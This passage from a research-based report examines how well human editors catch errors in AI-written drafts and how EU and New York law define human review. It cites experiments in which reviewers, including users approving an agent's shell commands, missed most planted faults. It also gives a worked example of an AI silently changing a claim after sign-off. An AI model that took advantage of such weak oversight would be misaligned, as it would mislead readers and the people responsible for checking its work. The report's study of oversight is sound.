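Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with a simpler task. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had chosen themselves. The workers had to decide whether each figure was correct. The researchers scored only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

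Workers caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules on which emissions count, even though the rules were on every screen. One correct figure also required specialist knowledge. It looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

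An editor with the manual open would therefore probably notice the wrong figure in the cartridge post, but might well miss that the manual's figure applies to a different model.

Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This requirement led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). The result supports the worry about approval screens that require a paragraph of reasons to reject a draft but only a click to approve it.

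A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, but workers' attitudes to AI did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures, though they also rejected more of the right ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, workers saw the source table on the same screen as the one figure they had to check, which is easier than reviewing an article with 40 claims and sources elsewhere. However, an editor has a stake in the result and probably knows the subject better than an online worker does.

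### Confident people who missed the fault

Programmers also review AI drafts, and researchers can test objectively whether the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants knew that the check covered only the basics.

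They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An editor's assurance may therefore be poor evidence that a draft is fine.

Time spent was more informative, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although the repair itself may account for some of the difference. More skilled programmers also resolved more defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, but the pattern suggests choosing a reviewer who knows the subject over one who knows the tool.

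Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Articles have no automatic test for truth, but they go through spelling, grammar and plagiarism checkers. A draft that passes these can look as if someone has already checked it, just as code with a silent defect can.

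### When errors are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and the best-known evidence comes from image searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures made to resemble X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

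Wolfe and other colleagues called the effect "stubborn" in the title of a 2007 follow-up, and in 2013 they reported it among newly trained airport screeners.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a similar result from medical images. Students classified single blood cells as cancerous or not. In a group shown only 10% cancerous cells, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

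Taking a majority vote slightly raised the miss rate. If each person misses a cancerous cell 51.1% of the time and three people vote independently, the majority misses it 3 × 0.511² − 2 × 0.511³ ≈ 51.6% of the time. Adding more voters raises the figure further, because each is more likely to be wrong than right. In publishing, it is better to let any one reviewer stop a draft. Two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would then both miss a fault 0.511² ≈ 26% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because, as Epping and colleagues point out, people who work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes.

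How far this carries over to proofreading is uncertain. Someone searching a suitcase image can give up early, while an editor is supposed to read to the end. But the students had only one cell to look at in each image, so giving up early can't be the whole explanation. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect partly to a response bias, in which people answer "no" more readily when "no" is usually right. An editor who has approved 30 good drafts in a row could easily develop the same habit. Unlike a target in an image, a wrong number can't be recognized by its appearance, so the editor has to compare it with a source. That might make rare errors even easier to miss, but none of these experiments tested this on prose.

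If the effect does apply to drafts, most experiments on AI errors overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set. An editor who works with a good model may see far fewer faults than that. Better models would then produce fewer faulty drafts, but editors would catch a smaller share of them.

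Some evidence suggests that this effect does not develop quickly. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear influence on how people judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to form a habit.

### How a draft influences its editor

The Accenture professionals could have rewritten their drafts completely, but their final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to what one saw first anchoring. Some of the similarity is surely sensible, because there is no reason to rewrite a good sentence. It becomes a problem when the draft covers the wrong subject or leaves something out, since an editor who works sentence by sentence will keep the draft's structure.

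A draft can also change what its editor thinks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the model suggested. A reviewer whose views have moved this way is less likely to object to a slanted paragraph, because it now seems reasonable.

A very small study of journalists is the most direct evidence from publishing. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) had professionals turn news articles into short video scripts with an AI tool. An editor later found six major and eight minor errors in the results. The AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists hadn't caught them before filming. One script mentioned "training railings", and when asked whether this was a real expression,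 the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Most of the errors were faults of style or emphasis, such as empty dialogue and too few facts.

Medicine provides a more precise measurement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

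| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An organisation that judged its reviewers when the AI was mostly right could hardly have told the three groups apart. The exact figures don't apply to editors, because the radiologists gave ratings rather than editing text, and a 30% error rate is unusually high for a product in use.

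People can also follow advice they don't believe. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small study of chatbots that answer questions about company security rules, participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice. Four participants who rated their trust in the chatbot as very low still finished the task.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve one thing after another. The largest published figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

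That number alone doesn't show that review failed, because 97% of the commands may have been safe. So Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

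Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. Even so, only a very large difference in motivation would turn 13.6% into a good catch rate. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment also can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of rarity.

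Users responded very differently when Claude presented a plan for approval, rejecting it 39% of the time. Plans may give people more to disagree with, since a user can dislike a plan that is safe. But plans also arrive less often, and they describe something the user cares about in words the user can judge. A request to confirm "publish the cartridge post" is more like a permission request than a plan. An organisation that wants its editors to object sometimes should probably show them the text and its sources when asking them to confirm publication, and ask less often about everything else.

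Many people respond to frequent permission requests by disabling them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some may have had good reasons, but an "always allow" button in a publishing tool encourages the same response.

### Where the results conflict

Not every experiment finds that people defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants did an identification task, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among cadets, and both groups more often rejected correct advice. This may be partly because participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an editor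 normally starts with the AI's draft.

Expertise may explain other differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested specialists on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the subject or knowledge of it. That is encouraging for a newspaper with specialist editors, but the experienced radiologists show that specialists can still be badly misled.

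Doctors often don't use the AI drafts they are given for replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they did use. In one trial covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance, much as a good editor would. But they knew the patient and could easily write their own reply, advantages that an editor with 200 drafts to clear doesn't have.

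Such care takes time. The physicians in that trial spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations, from which researchers concluded that doctors may need more time to edit an AI reply than to write one. A company that budgets for review as if drafts were nearly finished may leave its editors too little time to check them properly.

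*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were clearest in decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake. Combinations did relatively better at creating things, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, and the average gain there was too uncertain to rule out zero. Combinations tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

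Reviewing a draft can be a creation task, as when an editor rewrites the cartridge post, or a decision task, as when a manager clicks "approve" or "reject". The meta-analysis gives some reason to prefer rewriting, though it covers models that are now very old. A later experiment, *Confirmation bias* (2025), again found no evidence that people working with a language model were more accurate than the model alone.

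Review can still be useful if it makes a draft better, even if the human and AI together don't beat the best possible performer. The strongest evidence of such improvement comes from medical notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers were correcting a record of speech, so a garbled word would often have been obvious. The paper also warns that omissions remain hard to spot, and reports that editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations, compared with the less than two and a half minutes per draft available to the imaginary editor with 200 drafts a day.

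### Remedies and what they cost

People rely less on wrong AI advice when they must commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). They tend to dislike having to answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

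An editor can't write every article before reading the AI's version, but can look up a few important facts first. Before opening the cartridge post, the editor could check the cartridge's life in the manual and write down "three months". The draft's figure of six months would then contradict something the editor already believed. This takes a few minutes per post and works only for facts the editor expects to matter.

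In *Confirmation bias*, some participants saw the model's arguments for each of two possible answers. They moved less towards the model's guess than people who saw no arguments, and were more accurate when the guess was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have moved to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. But the arguments didn't clearly improve accuracy overall, so showing them may suit checks where accepting a false claim is much worse than doubting a true one.

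**Highlighting uncertain claims.** The Accenture result is encouraging, and a newer experiment compared different kinds of highlights. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about invented company documents. They had AI answers to help them, many with planted errors, and could check the documents themselves. They scored 78.1% with no highlights, 84.4% when one colour marked suspect sentences, and 87.5% when separate colours marked claims that the documents contradicted and claims that they didn't support. Participants took about 11% longer with two colours than with one.

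Adding a written explanation of each suspected error gave 86.9%, no better than colours alone. Participants still ranked that version the most useful. They also opened the source documents less often, 9.08 times per 20 questions and answers instead of 12.25, perhaps because the explanation made checking seem unnecessary. The evidence for that difference is weak, but the difference is a reason not to choose a review tool by asking editors which one they like.

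Highlights can also be wrong. In a final test, the researchers reversed the labels on half of the items. Participants scored 90.0% where the labels were right and 78.6% where they were reversed. The lower score is roughly what participants scored without highlights in the main experiment, though that experiment used different items. Kamei and colleagues used a detector that labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly, on documents that the same model had written. A detector would probably do worse on real articles.

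**Showing sources.** *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that web search results helped people detect an AI system's false statements but made them rate the system lower, possibly because they noticed its errors and had more to read. A lower opinion of an unreliable system is a benefit to an organisation that publishes the text, though a vendor might count it as a defect.

Showing reviewers where a claim comes from can also mislead them. *HoT* (2025) tested answers that highlighted the facts they relied on. Users checked these answers in nearly 25% less time, but the highlights also tended to make them believe wrong answers. A link or coloured phrase shows only where a claim supposedly comes from, so the editor still has to open the source and check that it supports the claim.

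In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars judged AI answers to questions in their own fields. Without prompting, they rarely noticed invented citation details, and one noticed only because the error was in the scholar's own name. When they worked through a list of error types, certain kinds of invention were among the errors they reported most. With a similar list for the cartridge post, a reviewer might check whether each figure matches the manual, whether each source exists, and what the post omits from the manual.

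Studies seem to conflict on whether rewards help people catch AI errors. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* didn't help, but payment combined with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which used reasoning puzzles. Its 1,372 participants followed faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time, as quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. In one of the experiments, half of the participants could earn 20 cents and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the other half, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*.

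The feedback may have mattered more than the money, although the experiment didn't separate their effects. Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that feedback helps. After they showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the participants resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice could also explain the improvement.

Feedback may work best when many of the examples it covers contain errors. In the 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels, but in one version they made up half of the images that came with feedback. People in that version missed fewer cancerous cells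 but raised more false alarms, which in publishing would mean more time spent on good drafts. Editors rarely get feedback like this from their own work, because they can't learn from errors that nobody notices, so an organisation would have to plant known errors and tell the editor about them afterwards.

None of these experiments tested whether rotating reviewers during the day helps. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that shorter sessions might prevent some of the decline. But if a fresh reviewer catches only 17% of faults, rotation would still leave most of them in place.

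## The European Union and New York: what the law counts as human review

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch, but neither the European Union nor New York sets a minimum. Since August 2026, EU law has required organisations to label some AI-written text unless a person has reviewed it, so regulators have had to define what counts as a review. New York's legislature began with a bill that would have required human review of AI-written news, but the bill it passed requires only a label.

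### A label or a review

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required the "deployer", the person or organisation using an AI system, to disclose when the system has generated or altered text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning legal responsibility for publishing it.

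The Act therefore doesn't forbid automatic publication. A website can let an agent post articles on EU policy without anyone reading them, as long as each article carries a label. Reviewing an article only removes the need to label it.

The exception covers only text. A deep fake, meaning an AI-made image, recording or video that resembles something real and could pass as authentic, needs a label no matter how carefully someone has checked it. For example, an advertiser that approves a realistic AI video of a celebrity holding its product still has to label it.

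Authorities can fine a deployer that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An agency with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000, and a large group with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. National authorities do much of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

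### Which texts the rule covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. An internal newsletter doesn't count. The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, and its subject must matter to society and merit public debate. The Commission's long list of such subjects includes politics, public health, environmental protection, consumer safety, and economic and cultural developments that people may debate. The rule covers a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for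 people with a particular disease. It also covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, even if a person wrote the article, so a newspaper that adds such summaries to its own reporting has to review or label them.

Ordinary advertising copy and product descriptions fall outside the rule as long as they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. "Fits every standard jug" needs no label, but "Removes lead from your drinking water" might need one because it makes a health claim. The Commission doesn't state that one such claim always brings an advertisement under the rule, so an advertiser could still argue that a slogan isn't meant to inform anyone about a matter of public interest. The water-filter company's post about changing cartridges is probably exempt if it only gives fitting instructions. If the post also warns that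 an overdue cartridge can harbour bacteria, the company would be wise to assume that the rule applies.

### Who has to examine what

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body controls the content in practice and has the authority to approve, alter or reject its substance, for reasons such as a false claim or an untrustworthy source.

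Either human review or editorial control is enough. Read literally, this means that a chemist with no power to stop a text could carry out human review, and an editor-in-chief who knows no chemistry could exercise editorial control. Real review requires both knowledge of the subject and the power to stop the text. The Commission sets no minimum review time, but it rules out cursory approval.

It also rules out spelling and grammar checks, automated review, and an editorial policy that no one applies. Software that matches quotations to their sources can therefore help an editor but can't replace one. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system reviews and edits a site's articles, and a person then checks only the grammar. The imaginary editor with 200 drafts a day would also fail, at least for the drafts approved on the basis of their headlines.

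A review can meet this standard and still miss errors. The expert fact-checking that CNET promised its readers closely matches the Commission's definition, yet CNET published the article on compound interest with a simple sum wrong. The Commission doesn't specify how many facts a reviewer has to check, or how, so an authority applying the guidelines would have to decide whether an editor who didn't redo that sum had checked the facts.

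A publisher also loses the exception if an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. The publisher then has to add a label or, presumably, have someone review the new version. Version binding is stricter because it also covers changes that people make. Under the guidelines, the exception still applies if a colleague changes "three months" to "six" by hand, even though this misinforms the reader as much as the same change by an AI system would.

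The exception also requires an individual, editorial board or company to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission expects the publisher to make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. The anonymous operator of the MJ Rathbun agent couldn't have met this condition without giving up anonymity.

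### A policy on file, but no record of each review

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its fourth commitment on labelling deals with human review.

News organisations and other media providers that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, along with an overview of the measures and staff assigned to review. Under the Code, signatories don't have to document individual reviews, although they may record more.

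This fits awkwardly with the guidelines. According to the European Commission, the existence of a policy can't count as review, but a policy and an overview are most of what the Code requires a company to have on file. The two texts don't contradict each other, because the guidelines define what has to happen and the Code covers what a company has to write down. The practical difficulty arises when an authority asks about one particular text:

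| What the authority wants to know | What a signatory must have on file |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | A name, a role and contact details |
| Is there a review process? | A policy and an overview of the measures |
| Are there enough reviewers? | An overview of the staff |
| Did anyone review this text? | Nothing about this text |
| Did AI change it after the review? | Nothing about this text |

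The overview of staff may be the most revealing item. If a company has one reviewer working eight hours a day and publishes 200 covered texts a day, the reviewer can spend an average of at most 2.4 minutes on each. An authority could calculate this without any review records. It could also ask for drafts, emails and the publishing software's edit history, if the company kept them.

Errors in the published text are weaker evidence, because even a careful editor may miss one wrong interest rate. A reading list with ten invented books, however, suggests that nobody checked it.

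The Commission says that authorities will focus on whether companies that signed the Code have done what it requires. Companies that haven't signed must demonstrate compliance another way and should expect more detailed questions, so a company with a minimal review process may have a reason to sign.

There is a good case for keeping records light. If each record took two minutes, a website that publishes 100 short texts a day would spend three hours and 20 minutes on records daily, and that time might be better spent on checking. Mandatory record-keeping can also become a formality.

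News organisations also face a risk to press freedom. A file showing which facts an editor doubted, whom they called and what they removed would help a government looking for a journalist's source. Under the Code, the commitment must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

But that argument is much weaker for a filter manufacturer or a marketing agency, which rarely has confidential sources. The Code already treats media providers separately, so it could have required more from everyone else without affecting newsrooms. Without records of individual reviews, a company that checks every figure can look the same on paper as one that checks none, and can't easily prove that it did the work.

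Keeping a short record for each covered text would be a reasonable compromise outside the media. The approval record that version binding relies on would be enough, and software can save it automatically at almost no cost per text. It wouldn't prove that the reviewer examined the substance, but it would answer the last question in the table and part of the one before it.

### One sustainability report under both texts

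Suppose the water-filter company is listed on a stock exchange and hires an agency to write its sustainability report. The agency drafts it with AI, and the company publishes it on its website in November 2026. The rule covers the report, since the Commission's examples include AI-generated sustainability reports on listed companies' websites. The rule would still apply if the agency had generated the text before August, because the date of publication counts.

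The company and the agency first have to work out which of them is the deployer. If the company commissioned the report and left the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer. (The Commission's example is an advertisement, but the same reasoning should apply to a report.) If the agency used AI on the company's behalf and under the company's control, the company is the deployer. An agency that is the deployer must ensure that the report carries a label or qualifies for the exception, but its client controls the website. The agency therefore needs a contract in which the client promises to review the report properly or keep the label.

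An agency copy-editor corrects the report's spelling, and the client's marketing manager skims the finished version and approves it, but this isn't enough. The Commission accepts review by professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, so the client asks its compliance officer to check the report's 60 factual claims against energy bills and production records. At four minutes per claim, this takes four hours.

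The officer also needs to understand emissions accounting. The online workers Beck and colleagues tested missed most of the errors that they could spot only by knowing the rules for which emissions to count. A compliance officer who knows company law but not those rules might do little better, and it's debatable whether they have "relevant knowledge".

After the officer signs off, the agency asks its AI to shorten the summary, and the AI changes "Emissions per filter fell by 18%" to "emissions fell by 18%". If the company made 30% more filters than the year before, its total emissions rose by about 7% (0.82 × 1.30 ≈ 1.07). The change is substantive, so the exception no longer applies and the report needs a label or another review.

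Suppose a reader complains. If the company is the deployer and has signed the Code, it can produce a policy, the name of the responsible person and a statement that a compliance officer checks every report. It doesn't have to produce the officer's notes or the version the officer approved. If it kept neither, an authority would have to rely on the officer's memory. The paperwork would be the same if the officer had approved the report in two minutes, or if AI had not been used on the summary.

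### How data-protection law handles the same problem

Several years earlier, data-protection regulators had to decide what counts as human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. A company can avoid the rule by involving a person in the decision, just as a publisher can avoid the label by having a person review the text. Both laws give organisations a reason to add a person who does very little.

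In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities required human oversight of such decisions to be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it doesn't count. In 2023 the Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

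These tests are stricter than the AI Act guidelines in requiring the same person to have both competence and authority. They also give more weight to whether the person influences the outcome, so an employee who agreed with the computer 1,000 times in a row would raise doubts about their review. Under the AI Act guidelines, an editor who examines a good draft closely and changes nothing has still reviewed it. That makes sense for publishing, where review is meant to stop bad drafts without changing good ones.

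The data-protection authorities' approach to records is closer to the Code's. They say companies should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, as part of assessing the risks to people's data. This record describes the process and doesn't require a file on every decision.

But complaints are likely to expose fewer sham reviews in publishing than in lending. Someone who is refused a loan knows about the refusal and has a reason to challenge it, while a reader of an unlabelled article may never suspect that AI wrote it. This strengthens the case for keeping some record of each review.

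### New York: how a duty to review disappeared

New York's FAIR News Act, a bill Senator Patricia Fahy introduced in July 2025, covers news media broadly, including websites, newsletters, podcasts, and sports and entertainment reports. The original text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required a human worker to review, before publication, any news content created wholly or materially by generative AI. The worker needed the authority to "approve, deny, or modify" it.

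*Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026), a February press release from the New York State Senate, described the reviewer as a human employee with editorial control.

The original bill would generally have prevented automatic publication of substantially AI-made news, because it required both human review and a label. EU law requires only one of the two. But the bill was weaker on the quality of the review. It required the reviewer to have authority and didn't mention knowledge, fact-checking or sources, so an employee who clicked "approve" on everything might have satisfied it.

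Accounts differ on whether this duty survived. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026), an article marked as AI-assisted, reported that the bill passed in June would require a human editor's review. Manfredi (2026), in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, said the bill included both labelling and safeguards to protect journalists. Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reported that only the labelling requirement had survived.

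S8451-B, the version that passed, consists of the legislature's intent, definitions, the labelling requirement and enforcement. It requires no review and includes no safeguards for journalists' sources.

The confusion is understandable, because the Senate and the Assembly amended their bills separately. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page shows that the Assembly's "A" version still had a section on oversight of AI, while the Senate's "A" version had already dropped it:

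| Version | Human review before publication | Label | Enforcement section |
|---|---|---|---|
| S8451, the original Senate bill | Yes | Yes | No |
| A8962-A, amended Assembly bill | Yes | Yes | No |
| S8451-A, amended Senate bill | No | Yes | No |
| S8451-B, passed in June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

The label must appear at the top of a page or image, or at the start of an audio recording, if generative AI "substantially" created the content. The attorney general could ask a court to order a publisher to stop violating the rule. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If it counted each article as a separate offence, a publisher with 77 unlabelled articles, the number CNET published, would owe $1,000 + 76 × $5,000 = $381,000.

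### The copyright exemption

The New York State Senate's text of S8451-B also exempts content eligible for copyright registration. This exemption probably matters more than the penalties. U.S. copyright requires a human author. *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* (Calvert, 2026) explains that a work generated entirely by AI can't currently get protection, but a larger work can include AI material and still qualify as a whole. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* concludes that the bill may have little practical effect because nearly everything the association's members broadcast is eligible.

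The New York bill's exemption resembles the EU's, since human work on a text can remove the need for a label. But the New York exemption depends on copyright, and therefore on what a person creates, while the EU exception depends on what a person checks. An editor who rewrites and rearranges an AI draft may create something eligible for copyright without verifying any facts. Another editor might check all 60 claims in a draft, find them correct and change nothing, which probably adds no authorship. Under the New York bill, the unchecked article could be published without a label, but the checked article would need one. Under the EU guidelines, only the unchecked article would need a label, if both were about matters of public interest and someone held editorial responsibility for the checked one.

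### Trust, free speech and the governor

Supporters argue that readers should know when a computer produced their news. In the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), Fahy presents the bill as a way to protect trust in reporting and the journalists who do it. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, told Ethics and Journalism that newsrooms' own AI guidelines are "not enforceable" and that newsrooms can change them "at will."

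The unions had wanted more than labels, and several endorsed compulsory human oversight in the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026). The Freelancers Union pointed out that some newsrooms had negotiated protections through their unions but most freelancers had none.

They had a point about the limits of a label. A label at the top of the Sun-Times reading list might have made readers suspicious, but it would not have removed the ten false entries.

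Opponents object mainly on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally bars the government from forcing people to express its preferred message, and Calvert notes that the Supreme Court has applied this rule to newspapers' editorial choices. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Ethics and Journalism that advertising has less protection than editorial speech, so laws on labelling advertisements are a poor precedent. Rottman also worries that a court order could stop a publication and that officials could use this power for political censorship.

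A duty to review would probably have met even stronger resistance, because it would have regulated how a newsroom prepares a story as well as what it prints. The EU avoids part of this problem by letting media organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures.

The bill also doesn't define "substantially", so an editor can't tell whether AI transcription or translation would require a label. According to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), newsrooms might respond by labelling everything or giving up AI, and small newsrooms could least afford legal advice. If every article carried a label, readers couldn't use the labels to tell which ones a person had checked.

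The broadcasters add that a station could be liable for material from an outside supplier even if it didn't know that the supplier had used AI. The text doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't make knowledge a condition of liability. The Sun-Times, for example, didn't know that its supplier had used AI for its summer supplement. Liability in such cases would seem harsh, but it would give a newspaper a strong reason to ask its suppliers how they produced the pages.

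The bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). At the start of October, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed it, and she has until 31 December 2026 to do so. If she signs it that day, it will take effect on 1 March 2027.

Hochul doesn't always sign bills that pass by large majorities. In November she vetoed a different bill, passed almost unanimously, that would have required AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she thought it too broad and possibly unconstitutional, partly because it would have covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it also forces private organisations to display a notice about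 AI, and its definition of news includes entertainment programming. However, Hochul has signed a law that requires labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements.

Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that the legislature changes it. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, explains that under "chapter amendments", the governor approves a bill now and the legislature passes agreed changes the following year. Hochul did this with at least five of the 61 bills decided in that November batch. Such a deal could define "substantially" or narrow the copyright exemption, so what New York newsrooms have to do could still change after she signs.

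## Wikipedia: judging from the text whether anyone reviewed it

English Wikipedia's volunteers usually have to judge from the page itself whether anyone reviewed an article, whereas an EU authority can ask the publisher for drafts and emails. Many of the site's writers use pseudonyms, and most edits go live immediately without approval. The software keeps every saved version of a page, but not the chatbot conversation that may have come before the first one. Even so, since August 2025 the site's administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages, have had a rule that depends on whether a person reviewed the text.

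### Deletion for lack of review

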